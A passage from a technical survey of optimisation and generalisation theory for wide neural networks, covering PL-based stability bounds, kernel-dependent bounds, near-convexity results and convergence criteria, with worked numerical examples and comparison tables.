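Lei and Ying have h/(2μ) in the last term because they use a quadratic-growth constant that is four times too large. If all examples were identical and h = μ, their version would bound the population loss by half of itself. Correcting the constant does not change the rates.

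The first term falls like 1/(nμ) rather than 1/√(nμ). If nμ = 10,000, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.01, up to constants. The faster rate applies to the expected gap, and Lei and Ying note that a high-probability bound would add a term of order 1/√n. The second term shrinks as training continues, so they conclude that overfitting never happens under these conditions.

For exact fits the conclusion is stronger still. When L* = 0, the population loss is at most a constant times the training loss, and under SGD both fall geometrically towards zero. Lei and Ying present this as a benefit of fitting the data exactly. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, object that the case is trivial. With L* = 0, the inequality above reads

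E[P(θ̂)] ≤ (2h/(nμ)) · E[P(θ̂)],

so as soon as nμ exceeds 2h, the population loss must be zero. The condition can therefore hold only in problems where every exact fit of n examples also predicts all other examples perfectly.

Nikolakakis and colleagues give a PL bound that does not need n ≥ 4h/μ, though they consider it trivial as well. The problem of matching minimisers recurs in its proof. One lemma bounds the expected squared distance between the two runs' outputs for any algorithm, by applying quadratic growth to the two minimisers as if each were the closest to the other. The lemma is false without this assumption, which it does not state. If the loss does not depend on one weight, an algorithm can give that weight very different values in the two runs while both remain optimal.

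### Whether PL in a ball is enough

These theorems assume PL everywhere, which no standard network satisfies. Lei and Ying remark that PL in a neighbourhood of the minimiser is enough. For the argument to work in a ball around a random starting point, several conditions must hold at once.

Both runs have to stay in the ball, since the proof applies the PL inequality for one training set at the point where the other run ended. The runs share the starting point θ0, and the ball theorems keep each of them close to it. PL must also hold throughout the ball for both training sets. Applying the width proofs to all n + 1 examples, including the replacement, is one way to ensure this. Each training set's kernel is the kernel of all n + 1 examples with one row and the matching column removed, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue.

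Proofs that use distances need a slightly larger ball than the original training run does. At θ̂′, only the replaced example has a non-zero residual, of size ρ. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ in the ball, gradient flow from θ̂′ reaches an exact fit of the original set within a distance of ρ/√λ. The original training run may travel up to ‖r(θ0)‖/√λ, which is about √n times as far if the initial residuals are also of size ρ. For 1,000 examples, a radius about 3% larger is then enough.

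The constants G, h and μ then describe the loss in the ball instead of in the whole space. The ball theorems fail for a few random starts, but those starts also count towards the expected gap, so the loss must be bounded for them too.

An example by Charles and Papailiopoulos shows what can go wrong without PL. Their model has one weight w and predicts w²x² + wx. Its training loss has two basins separated by a ridge at w ≈ 0.598. If gradient descent starts close enough to the ridge, replacing one training example can send it into the other basin, which changes the loss on some test example by at least ½, however large n is. SGD with a step size of 1 leaves the ridge in its first step. With probability 1 − 1/n, it picks the same example in the runs on the original and modified training sets, and both runs end in the same basin. The example is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it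 seems, because the critical interval of starting points has a width of order 1/n and a random start would rarely fall into it.

If PL holds in a ball, the ball cannot contain such a ridge, because the gradient would be zero there while the loss was above its minimum. The stability argument therefore also works inside the ball, but the resulting bound has another problem.

### The size of 1/(nμ)

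A bound of order 1/(nμ) shrinks with more data only if μ does not fall as fast as 1/n. For the averaged square loss the gradient is Jᵀr/n, so

½‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr/(2n²) ≥ (λ/n) · L.

The PL constant from the kernel is therefore μ = λ/n, so nμ = λ and the sample size cancels out of the bound. λ cannot be large, because the smallest eigenvalue of K is at most its smallest diagonal entry. Each diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ is the squared length of the gradient of one prediction, typically a constant such as ½.

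The following calculation puts this into the theorems. If the residuals are at most ρ, the gradient of ½(f − y)² has length at most ρ‖∇f‖, so G² is ρ² times the largest diagonal entry of K. Then

2G²/(nμ) = 2ρ² · (max Kᵢᵢ)/λ ≥ 2ρ².

But when the residuals are at most ρ, the loss is at most ρ²/2. The bound is at least four times this maximum, for any number of examples.

The smooth version fails because its condition, n ≥ 4h/μ, cannot hold. At an exact fit, the second derivative of ½(f − y)² is ∇f∇fᵀ, whose norm is Kᵢᵢ, so h is at least as large as every diagonal entry of K. The condition is equivalent to λ ≥ 4h, which is impossible because λ is at most h.

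The table uses n = 1,000, diagonal entries of ½, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, so μ = 0.0001 and the loss is at most ½. The versions that require smoothness assume a smooth activation with the same kernel values and h = ½, its lowest possible value.

| Theorem | Main conditions besides PL | Result at an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and Papailiopoulos, uniform | gradients at most G, matching minimisers | gap at most 10 |
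| Charles and Papailiopoulos, pointwise | gradients at most G, bounded loss | gap at most 17, with probability 90% |
| Lei and Ying, bounded gradients | gradients at most G | expected gap at most 10 |
| Lei and Ying, smooth | n ≥ 4h/μ | does not apply, needs 20,000 examples |
| Nikolakakis and colleagues | smoothness, matching minimisers (unstated) | population loss at most 400 times itself |

Collecting 20,000 examples would not be enough for the smooth version either, because μ would fall to 0.000005 even if λ stayed at 0.1, and the theorem would then require 400,000 examples. In practice λ tends to fall as the training set grows, which makes all the bounds worse. Setting ρ = 1 is also optimistic. With ‖r(θ0)‖ = √n the ball has a radius of 100, and predictions inside it could change by about 70, so a G that holds throughout the ball would be much larger.

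A sharper estimate of μ does not help. Lei and Ying point out that one can replace μ by the ratio of ½‖∇L‖² to the excess loss at θ̂′. At that point only the replaced example has a non-zero residual, so the ratio is Kᵢᵢ/n instead of λ/n. The bound on the gap then becomes ρ²/2, which is just the loss of θ̂′ on the example missing from its training set.

More fundamentally, no bound that uses only λ, n and limits on the size of the loss can work. The kernel depends on the inputs but not on the targets, so λ is the same for true and random labels. Any such bound must therefore also hold for random labels, where the population loss cannot be better than chance.

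A large λ can even be a sign of poor generalisation. Suppose a linear model starts at zero and its inputs come from a very large set of perpendicular unit vectors. Then K is the identity matrix and λ = 1, the best conditioning possible for inputs of this length. Gradient descent fits every training example quickly, but a new input is almost certainly perpendicular to all of them, so the model still predicts 0 for it. The kernel is well conditioned because the inputs are perpendicular, which also means that no example carries information about any other.

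### Where the bound does work

With fewer weights than examples, K is singular, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and μ has to be found another way. Mishra, Raj and Vaswani (2024), in *From Inverse Optimization to Feasibility to ERM*, apply Lei and Ying's theorem to linear models that predict the unknown costs in an optimisation problem from past decisions. Their μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs x. This average approaches a fixed matrix as the number of examples n grows, so nμ grows in proportion to n.

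For inputs of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, μ is about 0.05. With h = 1, the condition n ≥ 4h/μ requires only 80 examples. With 10,000 examples and training to the minimum, the expected population loss is at most 3.2% above the expected training loss. The same numbers illustrate the objection of Nikolakakis and colleagues. If a model with 20 weights fits 80 well-spread examples exactly, those examples determine all its weights, so its accurate predictions on other examples are unsurprising.

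Lei and Ying's own experiments are in this regime, and neither involves a model with more weights than examples. On IJCNN, a standard classification data set, they took the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ and divided it by the number of examples. The result, which has to be at most ¼, fell to about 0.001 as they added data. They also trained a model with a single weight vector and a logistic output, and its test error was still falling after 100 passes through the data.

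### A bound based on distance travelled

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found a bound for wide networks that does depend on the labels. As in the first ReLU convergence proof, they train only the input weights, on inputs of length 1 with targets between −1 and 1. They make the initial weights small, so the network starts with predictions close to 0.

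A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, so the formula for the displacement in linear regression applies. With initial predictions of 0, the displacement is JᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of targets, and its squared length is

yᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

At large width K is close to its infinite-width limit K∞, so the weights end up within about D = √(yᵀK∞⁻¹y) of the start.

The second half of the proof bounds how much a network can memorise within that distance. The tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random signs εᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the network is linear in its weights and they move by at most D, the best possible match is, on average,

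(D/n) · E‖Σᵢ εᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖ ≤ (D/n) · √(Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²) ≈ D/√(2n),

because each squared gradient is about ½. A standard theorem bounds the generalisation gap by twice this complexity plus a small term. Since training reaches almost zero loss, the population loss is at most

√(2yᵀK∞⁻¹y/n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss here can be any function between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. For targets of ±1, the same bound applies to the share of misclassified inputs. The number of neurons does not appear, although it must exceed a large polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ.

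The general PL argument bounds the distance too, by ‖r(θ0)‖/√λ0, but that bound would be useless here. For targets of ±1 it is √(n/λ0), which turns the main term into √(2/λ0). As λ0 is at most ½, this is at least 2, while the loss is at most 1. The improvement comes from replacing the smallest eigenvalue by

yᵀK∞⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K∞. A small eigenvalue matters only if the labels have a component in its direction.

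For example, two inputs 1° apart give a kernel matrix K∞ with eigenvalues of about 1 and 0.003. The value of yᵀK∞⁻¹y is about 2 if both targets are 1, but about 700 if they are 1 and −1, because the network must then change its prediction sharply between two nearly identical inputs.

For random labels of ±1, the expected value of yᵀK∞⁻¹y is the sum of all 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n. The bound is then typically 2 or more, so it gives no useful guarantee, which is correct for random labels.

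For some simple targets, yᵀK∞⁻¹y stays bounded as n grows, so the generalisation bound falls like 1/√n. If the target is a linear function b·x, Arora and colleagues prove that D is at most 3‖b‖. With ‖b‖ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the main term is about 0.13. For comparison, always predicting 0 gives an average absolute error of about 0.26 if the inputs are spread evenly over 10 dimensions. They prove similar results for even powers of b·x and for sums of such functions. These results exclude higher odd powers because the series for the ReLU kernel contains only the first power and even powers of the inner product.

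### True and random labels

Arora and colleagues tested the bound on two classes of MNIST digits and two classes of CIFAR images, with 10,000 training and 2,000 validation images from each data set. They trained a network of 10,000 neurons with full gradient descent until the loss converged. They replaced an increasing share of the training and validation labels with random ones and compared the main term of the bound with the measured error.

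The two rose together, and the bound clearly separated true from random labels. It requires only the training data, so one can compute it before training. Earlier bounds based on the size of the trained weights can be computed only after training.

The researchers also tested their idea that networks fit true labels faster because these lie mostly along the eigenvectors of K∞ with large eigenvalues. True labels had much larger components along those eigenvectors, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Training was faster with true labels than with random ones, and extremely slow with artificial labels that pointed along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

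The network in these tests was far narrower than the theorem requires, so the agreement supports the predicted trend but not the guarantee. The bound also applies only to lazy networks, so it cannot explain why ordinary training reached higher accuracy in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues.

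## Since 2021: generalisation bounds that do not need PL

The stability bounds from PL fail for wide networks because they divide by μ, which is at most of order 1/n. Since 2021, several groups have proved stability without a lower bound on the tangent kernel. Their proofs also rely on the weights staying near the random start, but they replace PL with near-convexity, which means that the loss of a wide network curves downwards only very slightly in any direction around the start.

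### How far the loss is from convex

Take a two-layer network with a smooth activation, fixed output weights and inputs of length 1. In the Hessian of its averaged square loss, negative curvature can come only from the terms rᵢHᵢ/n, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of prediction i. The width proofs bounded the norm of Hᵢ by C/√m, where C is the largest value of |σ″|, so every eigenvalue of ∇²L is at least

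−(C/√m) · (average of |rᵢ|) ≥ −C√(2L/m).

For tanh with 10,000 neurons and a loss of ½, the lower limit is about −0.008, so the loss is almost convex.

Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, showed that the most negative eigenvalue controls the stability of gradient descent. They also varied the factor in front of the network's sum. With 1/m instead of 1/√m, the negative curvature shrinks faster with width and training is more stable, but the weights have to grow larger to fit the same targets.

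### Two runs that hardly drift apart

Consider two runs of gradient descent from the same θ0, on training sets that differ in one example. On the n − 1 shared examples, one step multiplies the difference between the two weight vectors by I − ηA, where A is the average Hessian along the segment between them. If the eigenvalues of A lie between −ε and H, and η is at most 1/H, this lengthens the difference by a factor of at most 1 + ηε. The example that differs adds at most 2ηG/n, where G bounds the gradient of the loss on one example. After T steps the distance between the runs is at most

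(2GηT/n) · e^(εηT).

The loss on any example then differs by at most G times this distance. While εηT is small, the expected generalisation gap is therefore at most about 2G²ηT/n. This is the PL bound 2G²/(μn) with the training time ηT in place of 1/μ. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 examples, the PL bound was 10, while stopping at ηT = 100 gives a bound of about 0.1.

The proof needs no lower bound on the kernel because it does not require the two runs to move closer together. It compares the runs step by step, which also avoids the problem of matching minimisers. Neither run moves in a direction that changes no prediction.

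Near-convexity is essential here because smoothness alone allows ε to be as large as H. With H = 1 and ηT = 100, the factor e^(εηT) would then be about 10⁴³. Earlier proofs for non-convex losses avoided this growth by shrinking the step size like 1/t. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) notes that the training loss then falls too slowly for the bound to be useful.

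### Comparison with a good nearby model

A small gap is worthless if the training loss is still high when training stops. PL guaranteed a geometric decrease. Without it, Richards and Kuzborskij compare the network with an arbitrary reference model θ̄, which need not fit the data exactly. For a convex loss and η at most 1/H, each step satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̄‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ̄‖² − 2η(L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θ̄)).

As long as the network's loss is higher than the reference model's, every step brings the weights closer to θ̄. Adding up the steps gives

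average training loss ≤ L(θ̄) + ‖θ0 − θ̄‖²/(2ηT).

This holds for every θ̄, so one can choose the model with the best trade-off between loss and distance from the start. For a network, negative curvature adds an error that shrinks with width. Write Δ for the smallest value of L(θ̄) plus a constant times ‖θ̄ − θ0‖²/(ηT). The expected population loss is then at most

(1 + c(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n)) · E[Δ]

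for some constant c.

The comparison makes the bound depend on the targets, and a single hard-to-fit pair of examples no longer makes it useless. Fitting two inputs 1° apart with targets 1 and −1 exactly, as in the bound of Arora and colleagues, requires a squared displacement of about 700, which would add about 7 to Δ at ηT = 100. A reference model that predicts 0 for both has a loss of ½ on each, which adds only 0.001 to the average over 1,000 examples. Gradient descent stopped at this time has not fitted the pair either, and the bound does not include the displacement needed to fit it.

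If the reference model is the exact fit of the linear approximation, its distance from the starting point is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). With ηT = n, Δ is of order yᵀK⁻¹y/n, the quantity in the bound of Arora and colleagues. This special case again needs a well-conditioned kernel, but the general bound doesn't. The network itself may also have an exact fit closer to the starting point than the linear approximation's.

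The comparison also covers noisy targets. Suppose a network at a fixed distance from θ0 predicts the average target for every input, so its only loss comes from noise. If ηT grows like n^a with 0 < a < 1, the distance term and the generalisation gap both vanish as n grows, and the population loss approaches the noise level. This result depends on stopping early, because an exact fit would reproduce the noise.

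### From (ηT)⁵ to (ηT)³ neurons

The required width depends on how far the weights can move. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², so the sum of η‖∇L‖² over T steps is at most 2L(θ0). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path is no longer than √(2L(θ0)ηT). This bound does not need PL, but the ball it gives for the weights grows with the training time.

Two runs can then be about √(ηT) apart, and the residuals on the segment between them can be of the same order. This makes ε of order √(ηT/m), so keeping εηT below a constant requires m of order (ηT)³. The comparison with θ̄ requires a larger m. The squared distance to θ̄ can be of order ηT, so negative curvature adds an error of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m to the training loss. To reduce this error to 1/(ηT), Richards and Kuzborskij require m of order (ηT)⁵.

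*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) reduced the required width to (ηT)³ by estimating these distances more tightly. Two runs whose training sets differ in one example should stay much closer together than two unrelated runs, and the paper bounds the distance between them by order (ηT)^(3/2)/n. It also shows that the expected squared distance to a good reference model stays bounded when ηT is of order √n. The curvature error is then √(ηT/m), which equals 1/(ηT) when the width m is (ηT)³.

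The table covers the case where the best network lies at a bounded distance from the starting point. With noisy targets, training until ηT is of order √n brings the population loss within order 1/√n of the best possible value. If the best network has zero loss, training until ηT is of order n gives a population loss of order 1/n. The neuron counts are for 1,000 examples and ignore constants.

| Result | Width for 1/√n, noisy targets | Neurons | Width for 1/n, no noise | Neurons |
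|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021 | n^(5/2) | 3.2 × 10⁷ | n⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Lei and colleagues, 2022 | n^(3/2) | 3.2 × 10⁴ | n³ | 10⁹ |

For noisy targets, the width n^(3/2) is below the n²/λ0² that convergence proofs with a fixed output layer typically need, but this result, unlike those proofs, does not guarantee an exact fit.

Lei and colleagues also analyse SGD that uses one example per step. SGD reaches the same rates with about n gradient evaluations, compared with n^(3/2) or n² for full gradient descent. However, the bound is for the average over all iterates rather than the last one. The training loss can rise from one SGD step to the next, so the proof uses induction to bound the distance from the starting point.

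These results still describe nearly linear networks. Within a distance of √(ηT) from the starting point, the gradient of a prediction changes by at most order √(ηT/m), which is 1/(ηT) when the width m is (ηT)³. Lei and colleagues place their result outside the tangent-kernel regime because their step size does not depend on n or m. This distinguishes it from some kernel proofs, but it doesn't let the features change much.

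All the bounds in the table hold in expectation and require a smooth activation. The required width grows with the training time, so at a fixed width the bounds do not apply to training that continues indefinitely.

### Logistic loss: a margin instead of λ0

For classification with labels yᵢ = ±1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive if f(xᵢ) has the correct sign. This is cross-entropy for two classes, so it has no finite minimiser on data that the network can classify perfectly, and the PL inequality does not hold. But its gradient shrinks as the loss falls, which limits how far the weights move.

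Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, measure the difficulty of the data by a margin γ. The margin is the largest γ for which the weights can move from the start in a direction of length 1, with no neuron moving more than 1/√m, so that yᵢf(xᵢ) rises at a rate of at least γ for every example. It is defined in the limit of infinite width and cannot exceed ½ for the ReLU.

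If the network starts with output 0 and is nearly linear, moving a distance D in this direction raises every yᵢf(xᵢ) to about γD. The loss is then at most e^(−γD), so a model with loss ε lies within about log(1/ε)/γ of the start. For γ = ½ and ε = 0.001, this distance is about 14. Setting ε = 1/T in the comparison argument then shows that the average training loss is at most of order log²T/(γ²ηT).

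An exact fit must reach n prescribed values, so the proofs require the weights to be able to change the predictions in all n directions. λ0 measures how strongly they can do so in the hardest direction. Classification needs only one direction that suits the actual labels. If λ0 is positive, the margin is at least λ0/n, but it can be large even when λ0 is tiny. For two inputs 1° apart, λ0 is about 0.003 regardless of the labels, while the margin is about 0.5 if the labels agree and at most 0.04 if they differ.

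The margin also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Averaging the condition over all examples and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

γ ≤ √(yᵀK∞y)/n.

For random labels, the expected value of yᵀK∞y is n/2, so γ is typically at most of order 1/√n. Ji and Telgarsky state an upper bound of 1/√(20n), but its constant is too small. When the inputs are perpendicular, √(yᵀK∞y)/n equals 1/√(2n) for any labels, and γ can come close to this value.

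### Why a polylogarithmic width is enough

For ReLU networks, Ji and Telgarsky require a width of order

(log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε))/γ⁸,

where δ is the permitted failure probability and ε the target for the training loss. Li and Liang's earlier width for a similar loss grew polynomially with 1/ε. The difference comes from adding up the movement more carefully. In each step, a neuron moves by at most η/√m times the average slope of the logistic loss, and this slope is never larger than the loss itself. The new proof shows that the slopes, multiplied by η and summed over training, stay below a multiple of log(1/ε)/γ², up to a term in n and δ. Earlier proofs had bounded this sum in a way that introduced a factor of √T.

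The required width can be very large even when it is polylogarithmic. With γ = ½, 1,000 examples, a target loss of 0.01 and a 90% chance of success, the theorem's explicit formula gives 2 × 10⁹ neurons. A million examples with the same margin would need only 25% more. But a single pair of inputs 1° apart with opposite labels would multiply the width by at least 10⁸. For random labels, 1/γ⁸ is at least of order n⁴, so the required width again grows polynomially with n.

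The margin of structured data can shrink much more slowly. In one example, each input has d entries. Exactly one of the first two is non-zero, and the label depends on which one. The other entries are random signs, and all entries are scaled to give the input length 1. The margin is at least 1/(60d), while the number of possible examples is 2^d, so γ need only fall like 1/log n. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that, for these data, a network with fewer than about √d/4 neurons has a linear approximation at the start that fails, with probability at least ½, to separate certain sets of four examples. The width required by lazy proofs must therefore depend polynomially on 1/γ, though 1/γ⁸ may be far more than necessary.

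Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, use curvature to explain the effect for smooth activations. The negative part of the Hessian contains the slope of the logistic loss, so no eigenvalue is lower than about −L/√m, and the loss becomes more nearly convex as it falls. In the argument with two runs, the exponent εηT becomes the sum of ηL(θₜ)/√m over all steps. The sum of ηL(θₜ) is of order log²T/γ², so a width of order log⁴T/γ⁴ keeps the exponent bounded. After about n steps, the expected test loss is of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms. Their general theorem does not involve the kernel and requires only that a model with a small training loss exist close enough to the start.

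The Ji and Telgarsky bound on the test error is of order 1/(γ²√n), which is weaker by a factor of √n. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor for the ReLU, with a bound that holds with high probability rather than on average. ReLU networks have no useful Hessian, so the paper proves near-convexity by counting the neurons that might switch on or off.

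They then bound how well the networks reachable by training can match random signs. Training confines the weights to a Euclidean ball around the reference model, and each neuron to a small ball around its own starting point. For a given example, most neurons cannot switch on or off within these limits, so they act linearly and the Euclidean ball controls their contribution. The few others are bounded more crudely. Ji and Telgarsky had used only the limits on individual neurons, which do not reflect the fact that the neurons cannot all move as far as possible at once.

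Although the paper has "minimal width" in its title, its explicit width condition contains the eighth power of log T. With γ = ½ and T = 1,000, the condition requires about 3 × 10¹³ neurons.

### Deep networks and optimal rates

Li and colleagues extended the ReLU result to deep networks in 2025. Earlier bounds of order 1/n for deep networks required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth. The new bound grows with the sixth power of the depth. The sufficient width grows with the 16th power of the depth, so going from one layer to ten multiplies it by 10¹⁶. The table omits logarithms and uses q for the depth.

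| Result | Network | Width | Test loss or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019 | two-layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023 | two-layer, smooth | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | deep, ReLU | q¹⁶/γ⁸ | q⁶/(γ²n) |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 | two-layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |

A positive margin for all possible inputs rules out noisy labels. Two papers by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover regression with the square loss and noisy targets. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* shows that deep ReLU networks match the best possible rates for kernel methods, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* shows the same for deep networks with smooth activations. Neither paper assumes a positive smallest eigenvalue.

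The rate depends on two numbers. The first, s, measures how smooth the target function is relative to the infinite-width kernel. A larger s means that the target has smaller components in the directions with small eigenvalues. The second, c, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how many directions have eigenvalues that matter, with c = 1 as the worst case. If 2s + c is greater than 1, the population loss exceeds the noise level by at most order

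n^(−2s/(2s+c)),

up to logarithms for smooth activations. No method can improve on this rate for every target that satisfies the same conditions. With s = ½ and c = 1 it is 1/√n, and with s = 1 and c = ½ it is n^(−0.8).

Gradient descent reaches this rate by stopping when ηT is of order n^(1/(2s+c)). By then it has fitted the directions in which the kernel, averaged over the data, has eigenvalues well above 1/(ηT), and has barely fitted the others. More data add ever smaller eigenvalues, which push λ0 towards zero, but training stops before it fits the corresponding directions much.

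Both proofs compare the trained network with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, for which the optimal rate was already known. For smooth activations, the squared difference between their predictions is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, times a factor exponential in the depth. Making this as small as the optimal rate requires a width of order

d · n^((2s+4)/(2s+c)),

times another such factor. With s = ½, c = 1, 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, this is 3.2 × 10⁸ neurons before the factor for depth. SGD requires n^((2s+5)/(2s+c)) instead. The width in the ReLU theorem is polynomial in the depth as well as in n and d.

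The theorems also require inputs of length 1, fixed output weights and an initialisation at which the network outputs 0. The stopping time depends on s and c, which are unknown in practice. Because the proofs keep the network close to its kernel, they show no advantage over the kernel. For example, fixed features fail to learn a single ReLU neuron in high dimension, and the task remains as hard for these networks as for the kernel.

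## Since 2021: PL at moderate width and along the training path

The ball theorems require the PL inequality at every point of a ball, although training follows only one path through it. In the one-point example, gradient flow fits the data with one neuron, but the ball condition requires at least 16. Some later papers still require the inequality on a whole ball, but choose a starting point around which it holds even for narrow networks. Others show that the PL constant stays positive along the training path.

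### Chatterjee's criterion

In 2022 Sourav Chatterjee turned the ball argument into a test for any non-negative, twice continuously differentiable function f. The current version of his paper, *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2026), defines α(x0, r) as the smallest value of ‖∇f‖²/f in the ball of radius r around x0, leaving out points where f is zero. If some radius satisfies

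4f(x0) < r² · α(x0, r),

then gradient flow from x0 stays in the ball and converges to a point where f is zero.

For a network, f is the loss and r is the radius R. With the factor ½ in the PL inequality, α(x0, r) is 2μ(R), where μ(R) is again the best PL* constant for the ball. The criterion becomes R² > 2L(θ0)/μ(R), and for the square loss this is

R · √μ(R) > ‖r(θ0)‖.

This is the earlier comparison of the ball's radius with the longest possible path, so the criterion adds no new mechanism. It does reduce a convergence proof to checking one inequality.

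Gradient descent with small enough steps converges in the same ball, whereas the general theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi needed a ball twice as large. The permitted step size shrinks to zero as the two sides of the criterion approach each other. In the one-point example with 17 neurons, the longest possible path is at least 97% of the radius, so the steps must be very small. Chatterjee's step size also shrinks as the number of weights grows, because he bounds the curvature by the largest second derivative times that number.

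### A special start for narrow networks

Chatterjee verifies the criterion for networks of any fixed width and depth if the n inputs are linearly independent. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, with σ(0) = 0. Training starts with the first-layer weights and all thresholds at zero, the weights between hidden layers positive, and the output weights large and positive.

A two-layer tanh network without thresholds or the factor 1/√m shows why this works. Suppose every output weight starts at A and every input weight at 0. The network then predicts 0 for every input, so ‖r(θ0)‖ = ‖y‖ for every A. The starting point is not stationary, because the derivative with respect to an input weight contains the factor A.

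Now take the ball of radius 1 and inputs of length 1. Inside the ball, every output weight is at least A − 1 and the slope of tanh at every neuron is at least 0.42. If s is the smallest singular value of the data matrix, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least

m · (A − 1)² · 0.42² · s²,

and the criterion holds once

A > 1 + ‖y‖/(0.42 · s · √m).

For 100 perpendicular inputs with targets of ±1, an output weight of 11.7 is enough with five neurons, and 24.8 is enough with one. Deeper networks need positive weights between the hidden layers because the first-layer gradient contains products of these weights, which could cancel if the weights had mixed signs.

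The proof uses a large output scale instead of large width, so it still relies on the mechanism of lazy training, as Chatterjee acknowledges. The larger A is, the less the input weights need to move.

Chatterjee's theorem requires n ≤ d, as does Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for any width. Even one hidden neuron can fit such data exactly, since its input weights can produce any required value on each example. Unlike the earlier theorem, Chatterjee's covers training all layers and allows activations such as tanh, whose slope approaches zero.

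He also shows that gradient descent from a standard Gaussian start converges with positive probability, but the probability his proof guarantees is tiny because every weight after the first layer must fall in an interval of positive numbers. In a two-layer network with 100 neurons, the probability that all 100 output weights are positive is less than 10⁻³⁰.

In a small test, Chatterjee trained networks with two hidden layers of five neurons for 4,000 steps. From the special start, the loss fell geometrically over several orders of magnitude, while networks with random Gaussian starting weights did not consistently reach zero loss. With ten neurons per layer, the random starts did better but were still often slower. However, the special start gives all neurons in a layer the same weights, and by symmetry gradient descent keeps them equal. The network therefore behaves like one with a single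 neuron per layer and can only learn functions of one weighted sum of the inputs.

### Stochastic steps under the same criterion

An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, extend Chatterjee's theorem to SGD. They assume that the mean squared noise is at most a constant times the loss. If the initial loss is small enough, SGD stays in the ball with probability as close to 1 as desired. On the runs that stay, the loss falls geometrically and the weights converge to an exact fit.

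The theorem also assumes that the loss stays above some positive value in the outermost shell of the ball. This conflicts with over-parameterisation, since the exact fits usually form a surface that passes through the shell. To satisfy the assumption for Chatterjee's networks, An and Lu restrict the weights to a set where every first-layer neuron receives a positive input on every example. Networks with weights in this set make only non-negative predictions, so none of them fits the data exactly if any target is negative. SGD also has no mechanism that keeps the weights in this set.

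An and Lu show that the expected total length of the steps taken inside the ball is finite and shrinks as the initial loss shrinks. As in Liu and colleagues' proof for SGD, this is enough to bound the probability of leaving the ball, so An and Lu's proof does not need the shell.

An and Lu also argue that the noise has to vanish with the loss. They construct bounded noise that drives the weights out of the ball almost surely, even though the step sizes decrease. But in their example every noise vector points in the same direction as the first, so after the first step the noise has a non-zero average, unlike the noise from drawing examples independently. The example shows that the criterion can fail when the noise keeps pushing in one direction, but it does not settle what happens with bounded noise that averages to zero at each step.

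### A few neurons in high dimension

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, do without the ball. They study ReLU networks with the factor 1/m in front of the sum, train both layers on the averaged square loss, and speed up gradient flow by a factor of m. Along the path they track

μ(t) = m‖∇L(θₜ)‖²/(2L(θₜ)),

the largest PL* constant that holds at the current point, adjusted for the faster flow. By definition the loss falls at the relative rate 2μ(t), so

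L(θₜ) = L(θ0) · exp(−2 × the integral of μ from 0 to t).

The loss goes to zero exponentially if the average of μ(t) over time stays above a fixed positive number, no matter how small the PL constant is away from the training path.

Their theorem requires nearly perpendicular inputs. Let G be the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ with its diagonal set to zero. Its spectral norm must be below

(min‖xᵢ‖²/√n) · (min|yᵢ|/max|yᵢ|).

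Each output weight must start at least as large in absolute value as the length of the neuron's input weight vector. With 4 log(n/δ) neurons, the loss on n examples then goes to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and a 90% chance of success, 37 neurons are enough. The best general bounds in the earlier comparison require at least n neurons, or 1,000 in this example.

Three facts make up the proof. First, μ(t) stays positive as long as every example has an active neuron. The kernel is a sum over neurons, and each neuron contributes the inner products of the examples on which it is active, multiplied by aₖ². Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each contribution is close to a diagonal matrix. This gives

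μ(t) ≥ (1/n) · (min‖xᵢ‖² − ‖G‖) · minᵢ (1/m)Σₖ aₖ²,

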